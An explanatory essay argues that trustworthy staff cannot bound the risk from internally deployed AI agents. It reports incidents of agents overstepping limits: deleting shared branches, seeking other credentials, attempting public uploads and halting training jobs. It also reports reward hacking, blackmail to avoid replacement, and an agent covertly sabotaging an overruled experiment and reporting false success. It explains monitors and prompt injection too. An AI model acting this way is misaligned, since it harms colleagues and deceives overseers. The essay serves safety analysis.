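# Why trustworthy users do not limit the risk from an AI model's own behaviour

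## How AI companies use their own models before release

Internal deployment is the use of an AI model inside the company that developed it, often before public release and sometimes without one. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use their models for their own coding and research. The users are employees, whom the company has interviewed, background-checked and put under contract, and whom it can dismiss. Such checks on a person's honesty, loyalty and reliability are called vetting. The trusted-user argument holds that internal use is low risk because the people using the model are trustworthy. Critics reply that a capable model with wide access to a company's systems can do harm that none of its users wanted, and that vetting users does not reduce that risk.

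*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apollo Research, defines internal deployment a little more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. That definition excludes staff use of a model after its release, when staff still have access to company systems that no customer has. The wider definition is more useful here because access to those systems matters as much as the release date.

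AI companies can use a model internally for weeks or months before they release it. In 2026, Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced abilities in cyber attack, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, describes this case in a guide for companies that must now report on internal use under laws in California and New York. Among the older cases that Stix and colleagues collected, OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before its release in March 2023, and Meta used TestGen-LLM, which writes software tests, only on its own Instagram and Facebook platforms. These are only the cases that companies or journalists happened to disclose, and Stix and colleagues say they had little information, so nobody outside the companies can give a typical figure.

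Some of the delay is for safety. Maheshwari and colleagues describe weeks or months of testing, evaluation and revision before a possible release. But companies also learn what a model can do by using it, and Stix and colleagues expect them to find many security holes and safety faults only after something has failed. If so, employees get the model when the company knows least about it. They may also get a different model from the one customers later see. Companies experiment with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with every request, including harmful ones, because they lack the extra training that teaches a model to refuse. Stix and colleagues treat the idea that internal models in general have weaker safeguards as speculation, since companies publish so little about them.

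Companies also have commercial reasons to keep a model internal. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that does part of their work is very valuable to the company that has it first. Withholding the model also prevents competitors from examining it. Stix and colleagues think these incentives could lead companies to keep some of their best models internal permanently.

### How an agent carries out a task

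A chatbot returns text, and a person decides what to do with it. An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. Suppose an engineer types this request: find out why last night's training job stopped, fix the cause and start the job again. (A training job is a long computation, spread over many chips, that produces or improves a model.)

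A program around the model, often called a harness, sends it the request and a list of the tools it may use. One tool might run commands on a computer, another might read and edit files, and a third might send instructions to the scheduler, the software that divides the company's chips among jobs. The model outputs only text, but instead of an answer it can write a tool call, a short structured line that names a tool and gives its settings. Here the model probably starts by reading the job's log, which it does by writing a call to the file tool with the log's location. The harness detects the call and runs the tool.

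The log is on a company server that requires a credential, such as a password, key or token, to prove the requester's identity. In the simplest arrangement, the agent runs inside the engineer's own session, and its call carries the engineer's token. The server looks up the token's permissions, which are the actions a given person or program is allowed to carry out. The engineer is allowed to read the log, so the server sends it.

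The server treats a command the same way whether the engineer typed it or the model produced it, because both arrive with the same token. Companies can instead give the agent its own credential, which lets the server tell the two apart, but the server still checks only whether the action is permitted, not whether it is wise or whether anybody asked for it.

The harness then adds the contents of the log to the model's input, and the model chooses what to do next. Say the log shows that a disk filled up. In three separate calls, the model lists the files on the disk, deletes some old checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training), and restarts the job. Finally, it writes an ordinary message telling the engineer that the disk was full, there is space now, and the job is running.

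The engineer made one request and got one report. In between, the model made a series of choices under the engineer's name, and on a harder task it might make dozens. The engineer never mentioned checkpoints. Some harnesses stop before certain steps and show an approval prompt, where the user allows or refuses the next action. Users can often switch these prompts off for whole classes of action, and how closely staff watch an agent changes as they get used to it.

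### What an employee's account can reach

If an AI agent works through an engineer's account, the most harm it can do depends largely on what that account can access. At a company that develops AI models, technical staff need access to the codebase, internal documents and computing clusters, and some of them need to start, change and stop training jobs. Some also need the model weights, which are the numbers that training produces. Weights are especially sensitive because anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model outside the company's controls. Companies do not generally publish which employees have which kinds of access, and any given account may not have all of them.

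Stix and colleagues distinguish between an agent's permission to read things, to write new things, and to execute, that is, to make changes take effect. In their software example, a company that uses a model to review its code lets it read that code, which may include sensitive algorithms and the company's own security and oversight mechanisms. If the model also writes code for training later models, it helps to shape its successors. If it can add its changes to the shared codebase without a person's agreement, that removes the last human step. Stix and colleagues noted that the best practice was for a human engineer to review such code, but worried that there would be too much of it for the reviewers to keep up.

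They wrote this in April 2025 as conjecture, with no public evidence of what companies actually allowed, but some has since appeared. Anthropic filed to go public in autumn 2026. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*, an amended version of the filing described a growing role for its model Claude in running experiments, making and preparing training data for later models, testing models and auditing their safety, and writing and checking code. An agent needs computing power to run experiments and read access to code to check it, so a good part of the conjecture now describes ordinary practice in at least one company. The list does not show whether agents there can read or copy model weights, or how often they can put a change into effect on their own.

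### How much of the work agents do

Most of the available numbers come from Anthropic. Its paper *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how far AI is speeding up AI development, and that this takes direct evidence from inside the companies. That is fair, but it means outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word.

Anthropic stated in its share filing that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. A few months earlier, The Next Web ran the headline *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Stix and colleagues cite a 2024 report that Google was using AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. Anthropic's daily volume of code per engineer also grew, to more than 45 times the 2024 average in the three months to the end of September.

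These percentages are less reliable than they look. Infobae, in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), noted that the company did not define a "contribution", which could be a line, a single change or a bundle of changes, and did not disclose how much of the code is used without human edits. Anthropic also acknowledged in the filing that no third party had verified several of its operating metrics, and it sells Claude as a programming tool, so a high figure helps its marketing. The figure may still be accurate, but it does not measure Claude's share of the decisions, because a person may have decided what the code should do before Claude wrote any of it.

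Anthropic's other measure, which comes closer to capturing decisions, is how much of its AI research and development AI performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI has no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a human supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the measured work had reached AL5.

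Anthropic's 26% figure should be treated with some caution because the company used its own product to rate its own product. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then studied how staff and AI carried out these tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels. A bias shared by both models would therefore affect the result. Such a bias is less likely to explain the steep rise since February, provided the method stayed the same.

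An outside check followed in November, after Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, to examine internal data and interview staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its models at about twice the pace of a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though with wide uncertainty. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* adds that METR found researchers using the models mainly as assistants, not as replacements. According to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, METR also found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This qualifies the 26% figure but does not contradict it, because a human still supervises at AL4 and the tasks that Claude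 leads may not be the most important ones. Readers cannot fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

The number of agents Anthropic runs at once may be the most relevant figure for the trusted-user argument. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most. The company had 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Infobae. That is between five and six agents running at any moment for every employee, including those in sales and those who are off work.

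People cannot read everything that so many agents do, so at Anthropic software does most of the reading. According to Mint's summary of the company's account, an automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion agent decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000 actions. A separate system goes through the records afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The blocking rate alone does not show how many of the blocked actions would have done damage, or how many harmful ones the monitor let through.

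### Misuse, accident, misalignment and trust

An internally deployed model can cause harm in several ways. One is misuse, in which a user intends the harm and uses the model to bring it about. For example, the engineer with the stalled training job might have a grudge and tell the agent to wipe another team's checkpoints. Stix and colleagues give a more serious example, in which an employee tampers with the training of the next model so that it and its successors stay loyal to that employee. An outsider who breaks into the company's network could also misuse a model.

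An accident is unintended harm caused by a mistake or a malfunction. For example, the engineer might type the wrong job number, or the agent might confuse two folders with similar names. Either mistake could delete the only copy of someone else's checkpoints.

A model is misaligned when it pursues goals or acts in ways that its developer and user did not intend. Suppose an agent is running a job that stops because a safety check failed, and the agent switches off the check because the job can run without it. The agent carried out the step it chose, so the problem was its choice and not a slip in execution. Stix and colleagues mention more serious scenarios, such as a model sabotaging its developer's safety work or giving the company's leaders misleading strategic advice, but do not claim that either has happened.

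Accidents and misalignment are hard to tell apart in practice. An investigator usually starts from a log of the model's actions. If the log shows a deleted folder, it may be unclear whether the model confused two names or tends to remove whatever blocks a task. Running the same task many times helps, because a tendency should recur, but some kinds of error will recur too. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) lists accidents, misuse and misalignment as things that companies may find harder to identify once agents do most of their software research.

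Trust is a decision to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is whether they deserve it. Firms often misjudge this, for example by trusting an embezzler for twenty years or rejecting an honest applicant. Vetting gathers evidence of trustworthiness, and the company extends trust when it issues the account. What that evidence shows depends on what the vetting examined. A check on an engineer's finances and former employers helps predict whether the engineer would sell the weights, but it is weaker evidence of whether they are careful with a delete command. When the engineer hands the job to an agent, the company also relies on the agent's choices, and the engineer's background check provides no evidence about those.

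## The argument from trusted users, premise by premise

Stated in full, the trusted-user argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Serious harm from a model needs a person who wants it or allows it.
2. Vetted, accountable staff will rarely do either.
3. So internal use carries little risk.

Premise 1 treats a model as a tool. When a script deletes the wrong folder, a company asks who wrote or ran it, and it seems natural to ask the same about an AI model. The word "allows" means the argument covers carelessness as well as malice. The word "accountable" means the argument does not rely on good character alone. Employees who misuse a model can lose their jobs or face prosecution, so even dishonest employees have a reason to behave. If both premises are true, serious harm from internal use should be rare.

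### Who makes the argument

It is hard to find a written defence of this whole argument as applied to use inside AI companies, and critics seem to describe it more often than supporters do. *Internal AI Tools vs. External AI Products* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a common intuition that employees are trusted users, that any damage stays contained, and that a Slack message can fix whatever goes wrong. The post calls this intuition dangerously mistaken. A critic's paraphrase is weak evidence of what anyone believes, but it shows that the intuition often comes with a separate claim that the damage would be small, which does not depend on who the users are.

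Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, comes closest to being a named proponent of this argument, though he was talking about soldiers. In February 2026, Anthropic wanted its contract with the US military to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Michael replied that law and Pentagon policy already covered both. "At some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing," he said, according to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*. He wanted to treat AI like any other technology, and said that if the military used it unlawfully, "that's on us". Breaking Defense (2026) also reported his view that existing surveillance laws and rules on autonomy were sufficient safeguards.

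Michael's reply works best against the worry about surveillance, which is about what people choose to do with a model. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that the models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. That would be a problem however well the soldiers behaved.

A version of the argument based on office work appeared in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's essay *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*. One commenter objected that AI is a tool, the next step after scripts and macros, and not an employee with intentions. Another described how staff used coding agents, in their limited experience. An employee gives the agent a task, reviews the resulting code and submits it, and colleagues then review it like any other code. On this view, accountability doesn't change, so the company needs no extra security.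 This is probably the best case for the trusted-user argument, and it is fairly persuasive for that way of working. The same commenter saw a problem with agents that put their own code into production, because nobody can hold an AI accountable for its mistakes.

More often, companies and lawmakers act as if the argument were true without stating it. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) noted in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's main safety policy had so far come into force mostly because of misuse by people. Kwon and Casper (2026) found that some AI regulations cover only models that companies release to others. Neither fact proves that anyone relied on the argument from trusted users, since misuse was the more familiar danger and lawmakers may have known little about internal use.

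One of Anthropic's software settings comes closer to showing this assumption in practice. The company runs filters to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, those filters were off between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate its models. A flag meant only for internal use had disabled them, along with the logging of suspicious conversations. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access to these platforms, but Anthropic later admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers it plans for.

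Anthropic then had a Claude model search every message the contractors had sent. The search marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, but 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Judging by this one AI-assisted search, these users behaved well, although many of them had not been properly vetted. Yet the company had dropped two protections for people it treated as insiders, and it did not notice for eleven months.

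Companies that do write about internal risk in their published policies tend to reject the trusted-user argument. In their guide to reporting on internal use, Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues quote OpenAI's safety framework, which requires safeguards against both misalignment and malicious people inside or outside the company.

### What the argument gets right

A company knows the name of every employee who uses its models, but not of everyone who opens an account on a public service. Shlegeris points out that a company usually has far fewer engineers than customers. Engineers also have less chance to keep probing the company's defences, because the company can often dismiss or prosecute those it catches. Logs can link an action to an account. Staff know what normal work looks like, so they are better placed than customers to notice a model behaving oddly, and they know whom to tell.

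Some of these advantages conflict. Stix and colleagues consider three groups that might have access to an internal model: the whole company, selected teams, or a few leaders. They think choosing teams by expertise, security clearance or seniority could lower the risk without removing it. But while a smaller group contains fewer people who might misuse the model, it also means less accountability and fewer people who can see what the model does and blow the whistle.

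Records of who did what help only if somebody keeps and reviews them. In April 2026, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had obtained a key and were using models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that one of the models was Mythos Preview and that the access had lasted several weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took model weights or customer data.

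Vetting can also miss people who are determined to deceive the vetters. Delaney and colleagues warn that even world-class checks cannot eliminate the risk, because foreign agents are hard to catch. They cite Anthropic's admission that it cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders. Still, premise 2 is only that vetted staff will *rarely* want or allow serious harm, so a few exceptions do not refute it. We can assume premise 2 is true and test the rest of the argument.

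### Does serious harm need a willing person?

The conclusion depends on premise 1. If a model can cause harm that no person wants or allows, selecting people carefully does not reduce that harm.

Whether the premises are true depends on what "allows" means. Take the engineer who asked an agent to restart a stalled training job. The agent deleted old checkpoints to make room on the disk, and suppose another team needed them. In one sense the engineer allowed this, by starting the agent and giving it an account that could delete files. In that sense premise 1 is true almost by definition, since somebody always starts the agent or sets it up. But premise 2 is then false, because honest and careful staff "allow" harm in this sense every time they use an agent with real permissions.

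Alternatively, the engineer allows the deletion only if they know about it and let it go ahead. Premise 2 then looks plausible, since vetted staff would rarely do that. But premise 1 is false, because the engineer learned about the deletion afterwards or not at all.

A defender might propose a meaning in between, where people allow a harm if they fail to take reasonable care to prevent it. This works for short tasks, where reasonable care might include reading every step. It works less well when an agent takes dozens of steps for each request and an employee runs several agents at once. If reasonable care still means checking every step, staff will often fail to take it, and if it means checking a sample, a harmful step can get through without anyone being careless.

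Anthropic's *Risk Report* for February 2026 describes how a model with wide access might tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions. It lists three possible reasons, none of which requires an employee who wants the harm: the model might pursue dangerous goals persistently, pursue them only in some situations, or make a more innocent mistake where the stakes are high.

Anthropic considers serious harm of this kind very unlikely if models cannot reliably do complex technical work and people closely review what they produce. It considers the harm highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight, as senior staff do. In that second case, the likelihood would also depend on whether the models had dangerous goals and how well the company monitored them. Anthropic does not list its employees' honesty as a factor. The report does mention vetting users,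 but as a defence against chemical and biological weapons, for people whom the company exempts from its filters.

The February report also states that Claude Opus 4.6, then the model Anthropic used most internally, worked in settings both with and without human operators. An agent with no operator has no user to vet. The company can vet the person who set it up, but nobody is present to refuse what the agent tries to do while it runs.

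In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged catastrophic harm from known or situation-dependent misalignment to be less likely in external use than in internal use. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the trusted-user argument, but the comparison excludes misuse, where trusted staff should make the most difference.

Models' own behaviour also provides evidence against premise 1. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes recent incidents partly to the willingness of the company's models to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), a memorandum on government use of AI, argues that organisations should treat the model itself as a possible insider threat.

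For these reasons, Delaney and colleagues ask companies for two safety arguments, one about harm that a model starts and one about harm that an employee starts. Each should cover means, motive and opportunity. Background checks count as evidence only about employees' motives. For a model's motives, they want other evidence, such as tests that give the model an apparently unwatched chance to act against its developer, even from a company with excellent background checks.

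### Reducing a risk and bounding it

Vetting clearly reduces the risk from internal use, but the trusted-user argument works only if vetting also puts a bound, or upper limit, on that risk, because "internal use carries little risk" is a claim about how large the total can be. Asking a lorry driver to take it easy may reduce the lorry's speed, but the lorry can still go as fast as before, whereas a limiter can keep it below 90 kilometres an hour.

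The expected harm in a year can be written as a sum of two parts:

H = N·q·h + M·p·(1−d)·k

The first part, N·q·h, is harm from misuse:

- N is the number of users.
- q is the chance that a given user misuses the model during the year.
- h is the harm from one misuse.

The second part, M·p·(1−d)·k, is harm that no user asked for:

- M is the number of actions that agents take in the year.
- p is the chance that an action is harmful and unrequested.
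- d is the chance that somebody or something catches a harmful action in time.
- k is the harm from one that gets through, which grows with the agent's permissions.

Vetting acts directly on q. A company could lower q to zero and the second part would stay exactly the same.

The following numbers are invented. A company has 4,000 users, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing the model in a year. Both kinds of harm count as one unit per event (h = k = 1), so misuse contributes 0.4 units. Agents take ten million actions, and one in a million is harmful and unrequested, which gives ten harmful actions. The company catches 90% of these in time, and the remaining one contributes 1.0 unit. The total is 1.4 units.

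| Case | Harm from misuse | Harm nobody asked for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vetting | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 |
| Vetting cuts q tenfold | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| Perfect vetting (q = 0) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vetting cuts q tenfold, but d falls to 80% | 0.04 | 2.00 | 2.04 |

Vetting that makes misuse ten times rarer lowers the total here by about a quarter, though such vetting would ordinarily count as a great success. Even perfect vetting cannot bring the total below 1.0.

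In the last row, the company trusts its staff so much that it supervises their agents less closely. The share of harmful actions it catches, d, drops from 90% to 80%, which doubles the number that get through and makes the total higher than it was before any vetting. A smaller drop in d, from 90% to 86.4%, would be enough to cancel the 0.36 units that vetting saved.

Finding out whether trust in staff actually loosens supervision requires evidence rather than invented numbers. Supervision can at least be loosened by accident. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was building controls to stop its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. The missing filters on the contractor platforms are a related case, but those filters protected against misuse by people, so the case can't be used to estimate d.

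The formula is also a simplification. It multiplies averages, which gives the right answer only if the harmful actions that escape notice are about as bad as the ones that get caught. If the worst actions are also the hardest to spot, the true figure is higher. The formula leaves out users' mistakes, such as typing the wrong job number. And because it gives an average, it doesn't show how the harm is spread over time. Employees mostly cause harm one at a time, but thousands of agents may be copies of one model with the same fault. A company might therefore see no harm for years and then a great deal in one week.

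### The objection that good users also supervise well

The best reply is that the example understates what good users do. It lets them affect only q, by refraining from sabotage. Conscientious staff also write clear instructions, so the agent has less to guess at, which lowers p. They read what it did and stop it when something looks wrong, which raises d. On this view, the trusted-user argument concerns users' diligence as well as their lack of malice, and a company that hires well gets safer agents too.

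The objection is right that users can affect both parts of the sum. Suppose that careful staff halve p, to one in two million, and raise d to 95%. Agents then take five harmful actions a year, and an average of 0.25 a year get through. If vetting is unchanged, the total falls to 0.29, about a fifth of its original value. Good users could easily reduce the risk more by lowering p and raising d than by being honest.

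Background checks are weak evidence of how carefully somebody works, so vetting users does not establish that they will supervise agents carefully. A company that relies on its users to supervise agents would need to select and train them for that, and measure whether they do it.

The larger difficulty is that users' care is multiplied by factors they do not control. If the same careful company runs ten times as many agent actions, the total rises from 0.29 to 2.54, assuming staff check ten times as much work equally well. If it gives agents permissions that double the harm from each failure, the second part doubles again. A new model with a higher p can undo the gains even if employees remain just as careful. When an agent runs without an operator, there may be no user whose care reduces the risk.

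The trustworthiness of the users is one of several factors in the total risk. Trustworthy users can lower that risk a good deal, but a limit would have to hold even when the other factors get worse. Few safeguards meet that standard. Permissions come closest, since an agent without permission to delete a folder cannot delete it, whoever the user is and whatever the model is inclined to do.

### How much risk is left

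Nobody knows p for current models, so none of this shows that the remaining risk is large. In the example, p was one in a million. If it were one in 100 million and the other pre-vetting figures stayed the same, agents would contribute 0.01 units instead of 1.0. Vetting would then lower the total from 0.41 to 0.05, and the trusted-user argument would be almost right in practice. If p were one in 10,000, agents would contribute 100 units and vetting would hardly change the total.

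The size of k matters just as much. Setting h and k equal favours the critics, because an employee who steals model weights probably does far more damage than an agent that deletes some checkpoints. If the typical unrequested harm were a hundredth as bad as the typical misuse, vetting would again remove most of the total harm.

But the example's ten million actions a year is a modest figure. Anthropic's monitor examined more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 alone. At a billion actions a year, with the other numbers unchanged, p would have to be about one in 250 million for agents to cause as little harm as the unvetted users did.

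Showing that p is so low would take a lot of checking. If reviewers looked at three million actions chosen at random and found none harmful, they could be about 95% confident that p was below one in a million. For one in 250 million, they would need to check about 750 million actions and find none harmful. These figures also assume that reviewers recognise harmful actions and that harmful actions occur independently. The second assumption is doubtful because a single fault can affect every copy of a model. Tests before deployment could give an answer sooner, but only if models behave the same way in tests as at work. The August *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

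Companies' own estimates of the danger are fairly low. Bowman and colleagues estimate a very low but not fully negligible risk that misaligned actions by Anthropic's models would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. The Next Web reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, to reflect its uncertainty after recent incidents, though it said its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. These are a company's judgements about catastrophes involving its own products, and they could well be correct. But Anthropic bases its case for them on how its models behave and how it monitors them, not on the honesty of its staff.

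## How a model can do harm its user did not want

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, checks the agent's riskier actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. The four reasons are:

- Overeager action: the agent has understood what the user is trying to do, but takes a step the user would not have approved. It might use a credential it came across, or delete something that seemed to be in the way.
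- Honest mistake: the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy.
- Prompt injection: someone plants instructions in a file or web page, and the agent follows them when it reads the text, so an outsider gets the use of the agent's authority.
- A misaligned model: the agent pursues a goal of its own.

Anthropic uses "misaligned" narrowly in this list. In the wider sense of any unintended behaviour, overeager action is a kind of misalignment too.

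Of the four, only prompt injection requires someone to intend the harm. That person is an outsider whom the company never vetted, and the employee running the agent may not know that the page contains instructions.

When an agent deletes a shared folder, it may not be clear from the log whether the agent was overeager or mistaken, because that depends on whether it knew that colleagues used the folder.

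### Cases from Anthropic's incident log

Anthropic has published adapted versions of several incidents from its internal log of agent misbehaviour. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a codebase. Local branches are on the engineer's own computer, while remote ones are on a shared server, where colleagues may depend on them. The agent listed the remote branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and deleted them, although the user may have meant only the local ones. A saboteur could have typed the same request, so the user's honesty made no difference, but a more precise request might have prevented the deletions.

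In another case, a user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on the computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. That job could have belonged to someone else. Again the request was a little vague, but a human assistant would probably have asked which job the user meant.

Clearer instructions would have helped less when an agent hit a login error partway through a task. Without asking, it began searching for other credentials that might work, including ones that could have been meant for a different task. The user had not asked for this and could hardly have foreseen it. In another incident, an agent uploaded an engineer's token for GitHub, a service that stores code, to an internal cluster. This put the engineer most at risk, because anyone who could read the token there might have been able to act as the engineer.

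Anthropic attributes the deleted branches and the uploaded token to overeagerness. But it also says a misinterpreted instruction led to the deleted branches, which sounds more like an honest mistake, so the labels are rough.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes two more serious actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In one, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Companies vet staff partly to prevent leaks, but here the planned destination was internal, and the leak would have come from Claude's fallback.

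The other blocked action came during a long session, when Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs). It had also queued deletions that would have stopped training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic does not say what the user had asked for, so a careless instruction may have contributed. Still, nothing in the account suggests the user wanted to stop those jobs.

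Anthropic chose these examples to show what its product can block, so they are weak evidence of how often such things happen. To test the classifier, Anthropic collected 52 real overeager actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later check had flagged it. The number is small partly because somebody has to notice and label each case. The classifier let 17% of the actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, it treated a user's request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

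Customer sessions also provide some evidence. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Among sessions where users approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%. These are shares of flagged sessions, so the rates across all sessions should be much lower.

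More cases followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models submitting real forms and working around restrictions on websites, though the company considers the real-world impact minimal. Most of the cases came from tests, but Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* mentions one from a company researcher's own work, in which Claude Mythos 5 queried a state agency's database without paying the required fee. Anthropic describes most of this behaviour as persistence, meaning that when the model can't finish a task as given, it works around the obstacle instead of stopping.

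### How training can reward cheating

Persistence is useful in an engineer and an agent, and companies train for it. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader can only check some measure of success, such as whether a program passes a set of tests. Reward hacking means meeting that measure without doing the task. For example, a model asked to repair a faulty program might edit the tests so that they always pass. If the grader doesn't notice, the cheat scores as high as a real repair, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again.

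A model can also learn the wrong lesson without cheating. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known game-playing program that earned a reward for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

In February 2026, Anthropic found reward hacking in its own training, so it undid three days of work on Mythos Preview. The model had been writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had no reviewer. It had also been piling caveats onto its answers, which exploited a reward meant to encourage honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and wrong settings. Some faulty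 tasks had stayed in use because human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, though nothing suggests the reviewers were dishonest.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) studied what such faults can do in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 of Anthropic's training environments that were known to allow cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside computer systems and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before this training, the same model never launched an unauthorised attack in those simulations, which is good evidence that the training caused the attacks, at least for a model trained on so many faulty tasks. Anthropic's released models did not behave as badly in the same simulations.

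The cheating model looked well aligned when there was no obvious grader. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or seek reward beyond its current task. It pursued a high score recklessly, which is closer to extreme overeagerness than to a lasting goal of its own. Anthropic suspects that faults in training also contributed to the July 2026 incidents, in which its models broke into outside systems during tests.

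Reward hacking may also have wider effects. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, follows up an earlier Anthropic experiment in which models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated ones. Either way, the model has picked up the habit of cheating before an employee gives it any work, so choosing the employee carefully cannot prevent it.

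### Experiments on models with goals of their own

In one of the best-known experiments on this subject, run before Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025, the model read emails implying that a newer model would soon replace it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, it threatened to leak private information about the engineer responsible for the replacement in 84% of runs, even when told that the new model would have similar values.

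Anthropic's broader study *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025, placed models from many developers in fictional dilemmas. Some models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, and others took harmful actions in scenarios about corporate espionage and murder. Anthropic's 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Claude why*, reports a blackmail rate of up to 96% for Opus 4. The engineers were the victims in the blackmail scenarios, so their own honesty did not protect them.

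No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in that test. Anthropic now thinks the behaviour came mostly from the model's initial training on large amounts of text, and that later safety training, largely on ordinary chats, failed to remove it. Training a model on good behaviour in scenarios very similar to the test lowered its misbehaviour rate only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples to include reasoning about values and ethics, the rate fell to 3%.

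A perfect score on one test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like those in a blackmail test, and it almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models did.

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looked for new failures in newer models. In one simulation, the tested model worked as a research agent at an AI company, on a team that wanted to remove part of another model's internal workings. The agent had already objected that this would harm the other model, and the project lead had overruled it. An AI auditor ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models, and a separate model classified the results.

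Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. In one run, it arranged for the procedure to have no effect, then reported that the job had completed successfully. It admitted what it had done only after the project lead asked direct questions. Kimi K2.6 secretly made an unauthorised backup in one run. The other ten models never interfered secretly, but in 70 of their 200 runs they blocked or changed the experiment without permission and told the team. The users were researchers who wanted their approved experiment to run as planned, so vetting them more thoroughly would not have prevented the interference.

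The same study included a scenario where vetting users would have helped. A company founder asked the agent to hide from investors a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 tampered with the company's records in all 20 runs, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in one. This was misuse, because an honest founder would not have made the request.

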